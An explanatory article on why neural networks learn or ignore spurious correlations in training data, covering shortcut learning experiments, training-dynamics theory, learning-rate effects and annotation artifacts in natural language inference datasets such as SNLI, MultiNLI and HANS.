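# When neural networks learn or ignore spurious correlations in training data

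## Spurious correlations, and why finding one in the data does not show that a model uses it

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a statistical link in the training data between the right answer and a property of the input that is not part of the task. Most photographs of cows show grass, so a model that learns to name animals from photographs could identify most cows by detecting grass. Researchers have found models that depend on such links in image recognition, medical diagnosis and language processing. They have also found that models can ignore strong links and depend on weak or rare ones. The strength of a correlation is therefore a poor guide to what a model has learned, and much of the research is about what else matters.

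### Training, cues and shortcuts

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output using a large number of adjustable numerical weights. In supervised training, a developer collects examples that each pair an input with a label, the answer the network should give (such as "cow"). The weights usually start at random values. The network produces a probability for each possible label, and a loss function converts the mismatch with the true label into a single number. An optimisation procedure then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this number, and the cycle repeats with other examples. The most common loss function, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right label, so a probability of 90% gives a loss of 0.11 and 50% gives 0.69.

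Over N examples, training pushes down the average

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(f(x_i),\,y_i)$$

where $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label, $f$ the network and $\ell$ the loss. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, point out that this procedure takes no account of spurious attributes. A network that recognises the cow by its outline and a network that recognises the grass earn the same credit for the same answer.

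A cue is any property of an input that a model could use to choose its output, such as a background, a word, or the format of a question. A core cue is part of the intended task, as an animal's shape is when the task is to name the animal. A spurious cue correlates with the label in the training data but is not part of the intended task. It becomes a shortcut once a trained model uses it.

In the standard illustration, from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave photographs of cows to a commercial image-recognition service. For a cow in a pasture, the service returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For one photograph of cows by the sea, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore but no animal. For another, the closest label was "mammal".

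The main experiment used pictures from motion-triggered wildlife cameras. A classifier trained on pictures from ten locations mislabelled 19% of new pictures from those locations and 41% of pictures from locations it had never seen. Cropping each picture to a box around the animal, which removes most of the scenery, reduced the errors to 8% and 20%. The error rate was still more than twice as high in new locations, so the background probably doesn't account for all of the extra error. A failure in a new location shows that something the network depended on has changed, but doesn't identify what changed.

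In machine learning, whether a cue counts as spurious depends on the model's intended task. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) starts from the statistical sense of the word, a correlation without causation. The tide and the brightness of the night, for example, are correlated because the moon drives both. A model that predicted tides from brightness might still do reasonably well. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, illustrates the role of the task with photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear in front of water. The water is spurious if the task is to classify birds by their bodies, but core if it is to classify them by habitat.

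Definitions of "spurious" differ somewhat across the literature. Ye and colleagues describe a spurious attribute as "non-predictive" of the label, but the *Navigating Shortcuts* survey objects that even a correlation of exactly 1 can be spurious. The objection seems right, because a background that matched the animal in every photograph would still not be part of the animal. *Spawrious* (2023), an image benchmark, reserves "spurious" for correlated features that the classifier has picked up, so its definition depends on the model, while most authors use the word to describe the data.

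### The 2020 account of shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) brought together such failures, which had been reported under various names. It defined shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real-world use. Shortcuts do well on benchmarks largely because developers usually split one collection of examples at random, train on one part and test on the rest. If the cows stand on grass in the training photographs, they also stand on grass in the test photographs, so a network that only detects grass still scores well. Another network in the paper detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, which let it predict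 pneumonia from each hospital's rate of the disease.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a toy experiment in which a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore have separated them in at least three ways, by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by location. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes moved, because it had learned location.

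According to a footnote, the network was fully connected, meaning that each unit receives input from every position in the image. A convolutional network could not have used the location shortcut, because it applies the same small filters at every position. It would have had to follow some other rule, even with the same pictures, labels and correlations.

The 2020 account explains how a shortcut can pass unnoticed, but not which of several available shortcuts a network will adopt. Geirhos and colleagues held that networks always learn the easiest solution, and that ease depends on the architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation procedure together. But they had no independent measure of ease, and they listed what makes a solution easy to learn as an open problem. Without such a measure the claim is close to circular, since the evidence that a rule was easy is that a network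 learned it.

### Correlation is a property of the data, reliance of the model

We can compute the correlation between a cue and a label by counting examples in the data, before training any model. A trained model's reliance on the cue is how much its output changes when the cue changes and the rest of the input stays the same.

An invented dataset has 1,000 photographs, 500 of cows and 500 of camels. Cue A, grass, appears in 475 cow pictures and 25 camel pictures, so it matches the label 95% of the time. Cue B, a fence, appears in 350 cow pictures and 150 camel pictures, so it matches the label 70% of the time.

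| | Cow | Camel | Odds of "cow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 475 | 25 | 19 |
| No grass | 25 | 475 | 1/19 |
| Fence | 350 | 150 | 7/3 |
| No fence | 150 | 350 | 3/7 |

The odds ratio is the odds of a label when the cue is present divided by the odds when it is absent, and a value of 1 means no association. For grass it is 19 ÷ (1/19) = 361. For the fence it is (7/3) ÷ (3/7) = 49/9, or about 5.4. A cue's predictivity is the share of examples on which the cue alone gives the right label, which here is 95% for grass and 70% for the fence. On both measures, grass is much more strongly associated with the label than the fence is.

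Suppose we train two classifiers on this table, and one learns to predict "cow" whenever there is grass, the other whenever there is a fence. The fence classifier is more surprising, because it gets only 700 pictures right while the grass classifier gets 950, and a procedure that could extract both cues equally well would learn to use grass. But a network may be unable to extract the better cue, as with the convolutional network and location, and then the fence may be the best cue it can use.

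We can distinguish the two classifiers by editing one photograph of a cow on grass beside a fence. If we replace the grass with sand, only the grass classifier switches to "camel". If we keep the grass and erase the fence, only the fence classifier switches. The odds ratios stay at 361 and 5.4 because these edits don't change the dataset.

In this example, accuracy would also have revealed the difference, but it no longer does once a classifier combines a spurious cue with the core one, as real classifiers generally do. Let A, B and the animal's shape C each take the value +1 when they point to "cow" and −1 when they point to "camel", and let C always be right. One classifier computes the score 2C + A, another computes 2C + B, and each converts its score $s$ into a probability of "cow" with the usual formula $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Both label all 1,000 photographs correctly, because shape outweighs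 the other cue. Removing the grass from under a cow lowers the first classifier's probability of "cow" from 95% to 73% and leaves the second's unchanged. If a bush hides the animal, so that C contributes nothing, the grass alone decides the first classifier's answer.

Real training runs diverge in much the same way. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained the language model BERT from scratch five times on the same text. They then fine-tuned each copy (trained it further) twenty times to rate how similar two sentences are, varying only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. All 100 models performed about equally well, with ratings that correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90.

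The researchers then compared a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking", and recorded the gap between the two similarity scores. They used the correlation between this gap and the actual percentage of women in each profession as a proxy for a model's reliance on gender. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 depending on the model, and accuracy on the task barely predicted it (a rank correlation of 0.21). All the models had the same training data, including any gender correlations in it.

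Experiments with planted cues also suggest that a model may not use a spurious correlation in its training data. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes datasets with five planted spurious correlations and reports shortcut learning in four cases. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report that "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" at an odds ratio of 2.86 in a large collection of sentence pairs. They treat this as a reason to test a model, not as evidence that a model uses the correlation.

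### When two cues agree on every training example

If grass and fences occur independently of each other within each class, the grass-only and fence-only classifiers give different labels for about 320 of the 1,000 photographs. Fifty of the 1,000 photographs are counterexamples to grass, meaning that the spurious cue points to the wrong label. The fewer counterexamples a dataset contains, the less it helps distinguish a rule that uses the spurious cue from one that uses the core cue.

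*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes the extreme case, in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that uses the animal and one that uses the background are then both perfect on the data. Both cues have an infinite odds ratio, so counting cannot separate them. One labelled picture of a cow in the desert would show which rule is right, but neither the training set nor a test set from the same source contains one. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls a task underspecified when several cues each allow 100% accuracy on the training set, and concludes that choosing the right one requires information from elsewhere.

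A single network can learn both a rule based on the bird and a rule based on the background, as Lee and colleagues showed with Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They removed every bird on a mismatched background from the training set, then trained a network with two output layers. Each layer had to fit the labels while giving answers statistically independent of the other's on a separate set of unlabelled pictures, where birds and backgrounds mixed more freely. With labels for 16 of those pictures, they could pick the better output layer. Its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst, was 82%, compared with 35% for a pair of networks they trained independently in the ordinary way.

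Ordinary training on perfectly matched data does not always produce a network that relies on background alone. In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) varied the share of mismatched birds in the Waterbirds training set. At the benchmark's usual 5%, an image network called ResNet-18 averaged 84% on a balanced test but recognised only 46% of waterbirds on land. With no mismatched birds at all, it still got 34% of landbirds on water and 22% of waterbirds on land right. A network that used only the background would have scored zero on both. The networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, which probably helps explain why they still made some use of the bird itself, even though the background was enough to classify the matched training pictures.

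### Three kinds of detection

Data-based detection finds spurious correlations from dataset statistics, such as the counts in the grass and fence examples, without examining a model. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) note in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* that this approach cannot determine which correlations a model has learned and may overlook rare cues that have a large effect.

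Error-based detection infers shortcuts from a trained model's mistakes on held-out examples, such as repeated failures to recognize cows on beaches. It works only if the held-out examples include counterexamples to the shortcut. Păduraru and colleagues observe that this is a safe assumption for a few purpose-built benchmarks but rarely holds elsewhere.

Model-based detection examines or changes the trained model's weights or activations (the intermediate values it computes from an input), or tests how the model responds to edited inputs. It can expose a shortcut even when the data contain no counterexamples, but someone still has to judge which of the cues the model uses are spurious.

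## When an easier cue beats a more predictive one

An experiment with equally predictive cues, like the one with stars and moons, shows which cue a network relies on, but not how much more predictive another cue would have to be for the network to switch. To measure that, experimenters have to make one cue easier and the other more predictive, and they have to set ease independently of which cue the network ends up using. Geirhos and colleagues lacked a measure of ease that did this in 2020, but Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2024) built one into artificial data in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*.

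### Setting predictivity and availability separately

Hermann and colleagues distinguish a cue's predictivity, such as the 95% for grass in the invented cow dataset, from its availability. Availability covers whatever makes a model more likely to use the cue than the data's statistics would suggest. A model can more easily extract a more available cue from its input.

In their artificial task, each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, $z_s$ for the potential shortcut and $z_c$ for the core cue. The numbers come from normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred at $y\mu_s$ and $y\mu_c$, so a larger $\mu$ makes a number's sign match the label more often. This match rate, called predictivity, is 90% when $\mu$ is 1.28 and 85% when it is 1.04. The researchers kept the core cue's predictivity at 90% and varied the shortcut's between 50% and 90%.

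The network receives neither number directly. Its input is a list of 100 numbers,

$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1 and the $\alpha$s are amplification factors. Doubling $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut twice as large in the input but never changes its sign, so its predictivity stays the same. Amplification stands for whatever makes a real cue large, intense or repeated. In other runs, the researchers varied availability by passing a cue through several layers of a random nonlinear network before adding it to the input. A classifier then has to undo the scrambling to recover the cue.

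A classifier can use the shortcut without being biased, because the ideal classifier may use it too. The two cues correlate at 0.6 within each class, so they tend to indicate the wrong class on the same examples. With predictivities of 90% for the core cue and 85% for the shortcut, the best classifier gives the core cue about 2.5 times the shortcut's weight. If the shortcut's predictivity drops to about 78%, its best weight is zero, even though the shortcut alone would still give the right label that often.

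Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with a linear discriminant classifier, which finds the best straight boundary between two bell-shaped clouds of points. Both classified 900 test points on an even grid of values for $z_s$ and $z_c$. With the answers $\hat y_i$ coded as +1 or −1, a classifier's reliance on the shortcut over these $n$ points is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\left|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{s,i})\right| - \left|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{c,i})\right|\right)$$

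This measure is the classifier's agreement with a rule that follows only the shortcut, minus its agreement with a rule that follows only the core cue. It equals +1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core cue. The shortcut bias is the network's value minus the ideal classifier's value.

### When the less predictive cue wins

The standard network had eight layers of 128 units, and its hidden units used ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. When both cues had 90% predictivity, these networks favoured the amplified one. With enough amplification, they favoured the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core cue, and one network reached a shortcut bias of 0.53. The pattern held when the researchers changed the correlation between the cues to 0.4 or 0.8. The networks also favoured a lightly scrambled cue over a heavily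 scrambled one.

Architecture also affected the bias. When the shortcut was 85% predictive and amplified 64 times as much as the core cue, deeper networks had a larger bias on the same data. Linear networks, whose hidden units compute only weighted sums, stayed fairly close to the ideal classifier. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias, whether the units applied ReLU or tanh, a smooth S-shaped function.

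Hermann and colleagues derived a similar contrast mathematically. They used the neural tangent kernel, which approximates the training of a very wide network by a simpler method with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. From it they calculated how sensitive the learned function is to a rescaling of each cue. In a two-layer linear network, the two sensitivities are equal whatever the amplification. In a two-layer ReLU network, they agree up to the eighth derivative and differ at the ninth, where the difference has the same sign as

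$$\alpha_s^2\mu_s^2 - \alpha_c^2\mu_c^2$$

The ReLU network is thus more sensitive to the cue with the larger product of amplification and $\mu$. Since $\mu$ rises with predictivity, a less predictive cue needs more amplification to have the larger product. For example, the network would be more sensitive to a shortcut with 85% predictivity than to a core cue with 90% if the shortcut's amplification were more than about a quarter larger.

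Hermann and colleagues call shortcut bias an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures, but this derivation doesn't support a claim that strong. The derivation assumes very little spread within each class, replaces the ReLU network's kernel with a quadratic approximation, and gives the direction of the preference but not its size. The experiments measure the size, but mostly at much larger amplifications.

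### Backgrounds, birds and smiles

In a photograph, the background usually covers more pixels than the object, which naturally amplifies the background cue. Hermann and colleagues first tested the effect of area with artificial images of a circle and a square. The circle's colour encoded the shortcut and the square's colour encoded the core cue. When both cues were 90% predictive, ResNet-18 became more biased towards the circle as the circle got larger. When the circle had four times the area of the square, the bias appeared even if the circle was less predictive than the square.

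For real photographs, they used the Waterbirds benchmark, fixing the bird's predictivity at 99% and varying the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose for birds on matching backgrounds and fell steeply for birds on mismatched ones. An ideal classifier's accuracy would have changed much less. The same happened with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, when the label was "attractive" and the additional cue was a smile.

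These two results don't establish that availability is the cause. Hermann and colleagues inferred that the background was more available because its predictivity couldn't account for its influence. This reasoning is nearly as circular as the 2020 account of ease. Their better evidence comes from training new networks on edited images, with at least 500 networks for each type of edit. They enlarged the bird, blanked out parts of the background, removed the background's colour or fine detail, or covered the background with noise. As the background became smaller or less clear, the networks classified birds on mismatched backgrounds more accurately, although the background was just as predictive as before. Enlarging the bird also makes the core cue clearer, so the result of that edit is ambiguous, but the other edits didn't change the bird.

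The edits had a similar effect when the researchers trained only the last layer of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Pretraining reduced the influence of the background but did not remove it.

### How an easy cue slows the learning of a harder one

Those experiments compared finished networks, while *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) followed networks during training. Its datasets are made from Boolean functions, which take a string of bits, each +1 or −1, and return +1 or −1. In each dataset, the core cue is a function of some of the bits that gives the label. The spurious cue is a simpler function of other bits that agrees with the label on a chosen share $p$ of the examples, called its predictivity. The remaining bits are noise.

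Many of the functions were parities. A parity multiplies its bits together, so flipping any one bit flips the answer, and no smaller set of the bits carries any information about it. Parities become exponentially harder to learn by gradient-based training as the number of bits grows, so Qiu and colleagues could set the difficulty in advance by choosing the number of bits. They also used staircase functions, which are easier to learn because products of a few bits already give part of the answer.

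Their standard network had one hidden layer of 100 units and received new examples throughout training, so it couldn't succeed by memorising a fixed set. The network generally took longer to learn the core function when the spurious one was simpler, but even a spurious function almost as complex as the core function caused a substantial delay. Raising $p$ made little difference up to about 0.8, but beyond that the training time rose steeply. At $p = 0.99$ the network still eventually learned the core function perfectly. When the training set was limited, though, networks that started more slowly also ended up less accurate.

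One group of hidden units developed large weights on the spurious bits early and mostly kept them, while the other gradually built up weights on the core bits. Image networks don't have separate input bits to inspect this way, so Qiu and colleagues used linear probes, which are single linear layers trained on the fixed internal representations of a larger model. In a Waterbirds network, a probe for the bird drew mainly on 135 units and a probe for the background on 72, with only six in common.

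A shortcut can have its own group of units and still be spread across all of a network's layers. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compares image networks trained on skewed and on clean data, layer by layer, and finds that no single layer is responsible for the shortcut. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the spurious cue and later layers mostly by losing the core cue, in proportions that varied with the dataset and architecture.

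When $p$ was high, networks kept the spurious cue even after learning the core function. A linear probe could still recover it after long training, and the output layer still gave it weight. When $p$ was about 0.6, the cue gradually faded. Qiu and colleagues also retrained only the output layer of a parity network on balanced data, where the spurious cue was uncorrelated with the label. The average output weight of the spurious units fell from 0.97 to 0.01, while that of the core units fell from 1.53 to 0.57. Nearly all of the network's reliance on the spurious cue therefore depended on how the last layer combined the units.

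Networks learned the easier parity before the harder one, but they learned the two staircase functions largely at the same time. This matters for methods that try to find counterexamples by stopping training early and collecting the network's mistakes. These methods worked when the spurious cue was far simpler than the core cue, but they identified the counterexamples poorly on a harder staircase task.

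### A parity and a single bit, step by step

To illustrate the slowdown, suppose the label is the parity of four bits, and a fifth bit, the spurious cue, matches the label on 90% of the examples.

At the start, the network's output is near zero, so it gives each label a probability of about 50%. A training step changes the weight between an input bit and a hidden unit roughly in proportion to the average of label times bit, over the examples that activate the unit. For the spurious bit, this product is +1 on 90% of the examples and −1 on the other 10%, so it averages 0.8. For any one of the parity bits, the average over all examples is zero, because the other three bits make both labels equally likely whatever that bit's value. A unit gets a signal about the parity only because it activates on some examples and not others, and that signal is much weaker, so the weights on the spurious bit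 grow first.

They grow until the network makes the best possible use of that bit. Qiu and colleagues show that the best score is $\log(p/(1-p))$ in favour of the label the bit indicates. Here it is $\log 9$, or 2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 90%. The network now classifies 90% of the examples correctly, and its average loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.33.

This early success weakens the signal for the parity. Under cross-entropy loss, each example affects an update in proportion to the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. At first that probability was 0.5 for every example. Now it is 0.1 for the 90% of examples where the spurious bit is right and 0.9 for the 10% that are counterexamples, so each group contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the average. For the spurious bit, the two contributions have opposite signs and cancel, so its weights stop growing. For the parity,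 they add up to 0.18, which is 36% of the original 0.5. In general, this fraction is $4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of examples where the spurious bit is right.

| Predictivity of the spurious bit | Best score from that bit alone | Remaining signal for the parity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100% |
| 60% | 0.4 | 96% |
| 80% | 1.4 | 64% |
| 90% | 2.2 | 36% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 4% |

The signal falls slowly at first and then fast, which fits the jump in training time above 80%. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the jump also depends on which cue has the stronger signal at the start and on how hard it is to unlearn the spurious cue later.

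Since some signal remains, the network keeps learning the parity, which eventually determines its answer. If the parity contributes a score of 3 towards the right label, the loss is lowest when the spurious bit contributes about 1.2. The network then gives the right label a probability of 98% when the bit agrees with that label and 86% when it disagrees. It classifies every example correctly but still relies on the bit.

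Further training makes the parity's score larger and the bit's contribution smaller. Qiu and colleagues write that the best contribution from the bit tends to zero as the parity's score grows without limit, but minimising their loss formula gives a limit of 1.1, half the original 2.2. In either case, retaining the bit lowers the loss of a network that stops after a finite amount of training.

The argument assumes that the network has already split into separate parts, one of which has learned the spurious cue. Qiu and colleagues observed such a split in their experiments but did not prove that training produces it.

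### A theorem for very strong correlations

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a similar task from the first step of training, without assuming a split. The input has $d$ bits. The label is the parity, or exclusive-or (XOR), of two of them, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same. A third bit is the spurious cue, and the rest are noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. Its hidden and output layers both learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each update from a random batch of examples.

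The theorem covers what LaBonte and Muthukumar call a maximally strong correlation, where some counterexamples remain but their share of the data shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as the number of bits, $d$, grows. Under suitable conditions on the network's width, starting weights, batch size and step size, accuracy then tends to 100% on examples where the spurious bit agrees with the label and to 0% on counterexamples, so the network follows the spurious bit. This happens in a training run about as long as is enough to learn XOR without a spurious cue.

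The proof follows the weights through several phases. Very early on, the sign of each hidden unit's weight on the spurious bit comes to match the sign of the unit's output weight. The two weights then reinforce each other, and the weight on the spurious bit grows exponentially. The weights on the XOR bits can also grow exponentially at this stage, but the spurious weight starts out larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. In the long last phase, the network is already confident about most examples. This slows the growth of the spurious weights and suppresses the growth of the XOR weights, much as the parity's signal shrank in the four-bit example.

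Correlation strength therefore matters, even though networks also learn some rare or uncorrelated cues. For this network and training procedure, a strong enough correlation with an easy cue prevents the network from learning the core cue during the whole training run. But the theorem gives no threshold for a particular number of bits, so it can't be used to decide whether, say, 3% of counterexamples is too few. It also doesn't cover what would happen if training continued, so it doesn't conflict with the networks of Qiu and colleagues that eventually learned the core function with only 1% of counterexamples.

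There is no such theorem for weaker correlations, where the share of counterexamples stays constant as $d$ grows. The proof requires the spurious weights to keep growing, and a constant share of counterexamples can make them shrink again. LaBonte and Muthukumar ran simulations with 100 bits and usually only ten hidden units. When counterexamples made up 10% of the data, the spurious cue dominated. With a large enough share, several units began to learn XOR around step 500, while others kept the spurious cue.

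They also proved that XOR overtakes the spurious cue in an idealised model of a single unit. With a share $q$ of counterexamples, the weight on XOR initially grows at the rate

$$2q(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{q}$$

This is about 0.40 with 10% counterexamples and 0.09 with 1%, so the core cue takes over four times as long to catch up with 1%. LaBonte and Muthukumar do not prove this for the whole network.

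### The same data with a larger learning rate

The learning rate sets the size of each training step. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied it while leaving the data and architecture unchanged. For most experiments, they kept the learning rate constant during each run and trained until the network classified every training example correctly. They repeated each run with at least three random seeds and raised the learning rate until training broke down or accuracy collapsed.

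Several of Barsbey and colleagues' datasets contain planted spurious cues. In Colored MNIST, the task is to recognise a handwritten digit, and the digit's colour matches the label in 97.5% of the training images. In Double MNIST, the spurious cue is a second, brighter digit beside the first instead of a colour. In MNIST-CIFAR, the task is to name the object in a small photograph, and a digit shown with it matches the label 90% of the time. They also used a version of the stars-and-moons task with 10% counterexamples. In the test sets for these tasks, the spurious cue does not help predict the label.

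For CelebA, the researchers used a Swin Transformer, a newer type of image network, and measured worst-group accuracy. The table shows the lowest and highest average accuracy across the learning rates they tried. Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate.

| Dataset | Network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
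| Colored MNIST | ResNet-50 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Double MNIST | ResNet-50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | ResNet-18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| Stars and moons | Fully connected | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| CelebA | Swin Transformer | 40.9% | 48.2% |

Higher test accuracy could mean that a network has become better at the task in general, so Barsbey and colleagues also estimated which pixels contributed most to each answer. On Double MNIST, networks trained with high learning rates depended more on the digit they were supposed to read and less on the brighter one beside it.

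Their explanation begins with a network that follows the easy cue and gets the counterexamples wrong. Large steps quickly increase the network's scores, which makes it more confident in both its right and wrong answers. Suppose that, in a task with two labels, the network gives a score of 2 in favour of the label that the cue indicates. Its loss is 0.13 on an ordinary example and 2.13 on a counterexample. If counterexamples make up 2.5% of the data, they account for about 30% of the total loss. At a score of 10, the losses are about 0.00005 and 10, and the counterexamples account for more than 99.9% of the total. The next updates then mostly correct the counterexamples, which reduces the cue's influence. With small steps, the network can keep the cue and memorise the counterexamples instead.

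Across their runs, the higher the share of the loss that counterexamples reached during training, the more accurate the final network tended to be. That fits the explanation, but it is a correlation between two results of the same training run, and Barsbey and colleagues say a full account is still far off. The early part of training seems to matter most. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a network that started with a learning rate of 0.1 and switched to 0.001 after 1,000 steps got almost the full benefit of the higher rate.

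Other training settings have comparable effects. For ResNet-18 on Colored MNIST, Barsbey and colleagues moved accuracy between 68% and 90% by changing only the batch size, the number of examples used for each update. With momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, the range was 68% to 91%. A high learning rate combined with a penalty on large weights gave the best result, 94%.

In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks to sort coloured digits into those below five and the rest. The networks learned the colour before the digit. Smaller batches reduced the shortcut bias, while random image noise unrelated to the label increased it. In their theoretical analysis, updates from the whole training set favour the shortcut, while updates from small random batches favour the core cue. This analysis, like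 that of Qiu and colleagues, assumes that separate subnetworks for the two cues already exist.

The effect of each setting depends on the architecture. On Colored MNIST, changing the learning rate shifted the fully connected network's accuracy by about 3 percentage points and ResNet-50's by about 31. Which network coped better with the misleading colours also depended on the learning rate. ResNet-50 was 17 points less accurate than the fully connected network when each used its worst learning rate, but 10 points more accurate when each used its best.

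## Natural language inference: strong word patterns that models do not use

In the artificial tasks, the experimenters knew every cue because they had planted it, but ordinary text contains thousands of words and phrases that happen to correlate with a label. Researchers have studied these correlations closely in natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

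The premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch". It is neutral toward "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", because the dogs might be running for another reason. Each label should depend on both sentences, but datasets for the task contain cues that reveal many of the labels.

### Giveaways in the hypotheses

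Most of this research uses two large datasets. SNLI has 570,000 sentence pairs, with photo captions as premises, and MultiNLI has 393,000 pairs from ten kinds of text. For each premise, paid online crowd workers wrote one hypothesis per label.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only single words and pairs of adjacent words. It correctly labelled 67% of the test examples in SNLI and 52% to 54% of those in MultiNLI. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%.

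The workers had evidently fallen into habits. For entailments, they replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal", and for neutral hypotheses, they added a purpose or a reason. For contradictions, they used negation or an activity such as sleeping that conflicts with almost anything in a photograph. The example with the dogs comes from SNLI's instructions and may have led workers to write "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick". In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) counted 1,784 uses of "nobody is" in SNLI's training data, all in contradictions.

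Gururangan and colleagues then tested three models that read both sentences. The best one got 93% of SNLI examples right when the hypothesis-only classifier had also got them right, and 73% when it had not. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on giveaways. But a model that followed only the same giveaways as the hypothesis-only classifier would have failed on every example that classifier got wrong, so the best model was also using something else, presumably the premise.

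Hypothesis-only tests have since become a common check on new datasets. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports scores of 21% to 29% without the premise, below the 33% expected from guessing.

### Word overlap and the HANS test

Other cues involve both sentences. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) considers the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise. In MultiNLI's training set, 2,158 examples support this rule and 261 contradict it. In 133 of the counterexamples, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as with "I don't care" and "I care". A network could therefore handle about half of the counterexamples with a second shortcut based on negation and keep the word-overlap rule for everything else.

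To test whether models use the overlap rule, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The rule gives the wrong answer for half of them. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, were nearly always correct on pairs where the rule works, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% on pairs where it fails, although guessing would have given 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

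BERT can distinguish subjects from objects in other tasks, so McCoy and colleagues attributed much of the failure to the shortage of counterexamples in MultiNLI. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training set made the failures less severe. HANS gives strong evidence of a shortcut, but researchers have to suspect a shortcut before they can build a test for it.

### Searching the dataset for suspicious words

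In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to find cues without first suspecting particular ones. They argued that in a test of language understanding, no single word should carry information about the label. Even "amazing" should not indicate a positive film review, because a reviewer can negate it or use it sarcastically. Under this assumption, every correlation between a word and a label is spurious, and a statistical test can list them all.

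If a word occurs $n$ times and a share $\hat p$ of those examples have a particular label, the test computes

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

where $p_0$ is the share expected by chance, one third for three equally common labels. SNLI contains about 28,000 different words, so Gardner and colleagues required very strong evidence for each one, equivalent to a $z$ of about 5. A word that occurs 100 times exceeds this threshold if 57% of its examples have the same label. For a word that occurs 10,000 times, 36% is enough. The two words with the highest scores for the neutral label were "for" and "to".

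The test thus measures how strong the evidence for a correlation is, not how useful the correlation would be to a model. Gardner and colleagues illustrated this with a simple account of biased writing in a task with two labels. Suppose that whenever a writer thinks of an example with "amazing" and a negative label, they discard it with probability $r$ and think of another. The share of "amazing" examples with a positive label is then $1/(2-r)$, or about 56% if $r$ is 0.2. Collecting more data from the same writers doesn't change this share but eventually makes it statistically significant, so the test detects more artifacts in larger datasets.

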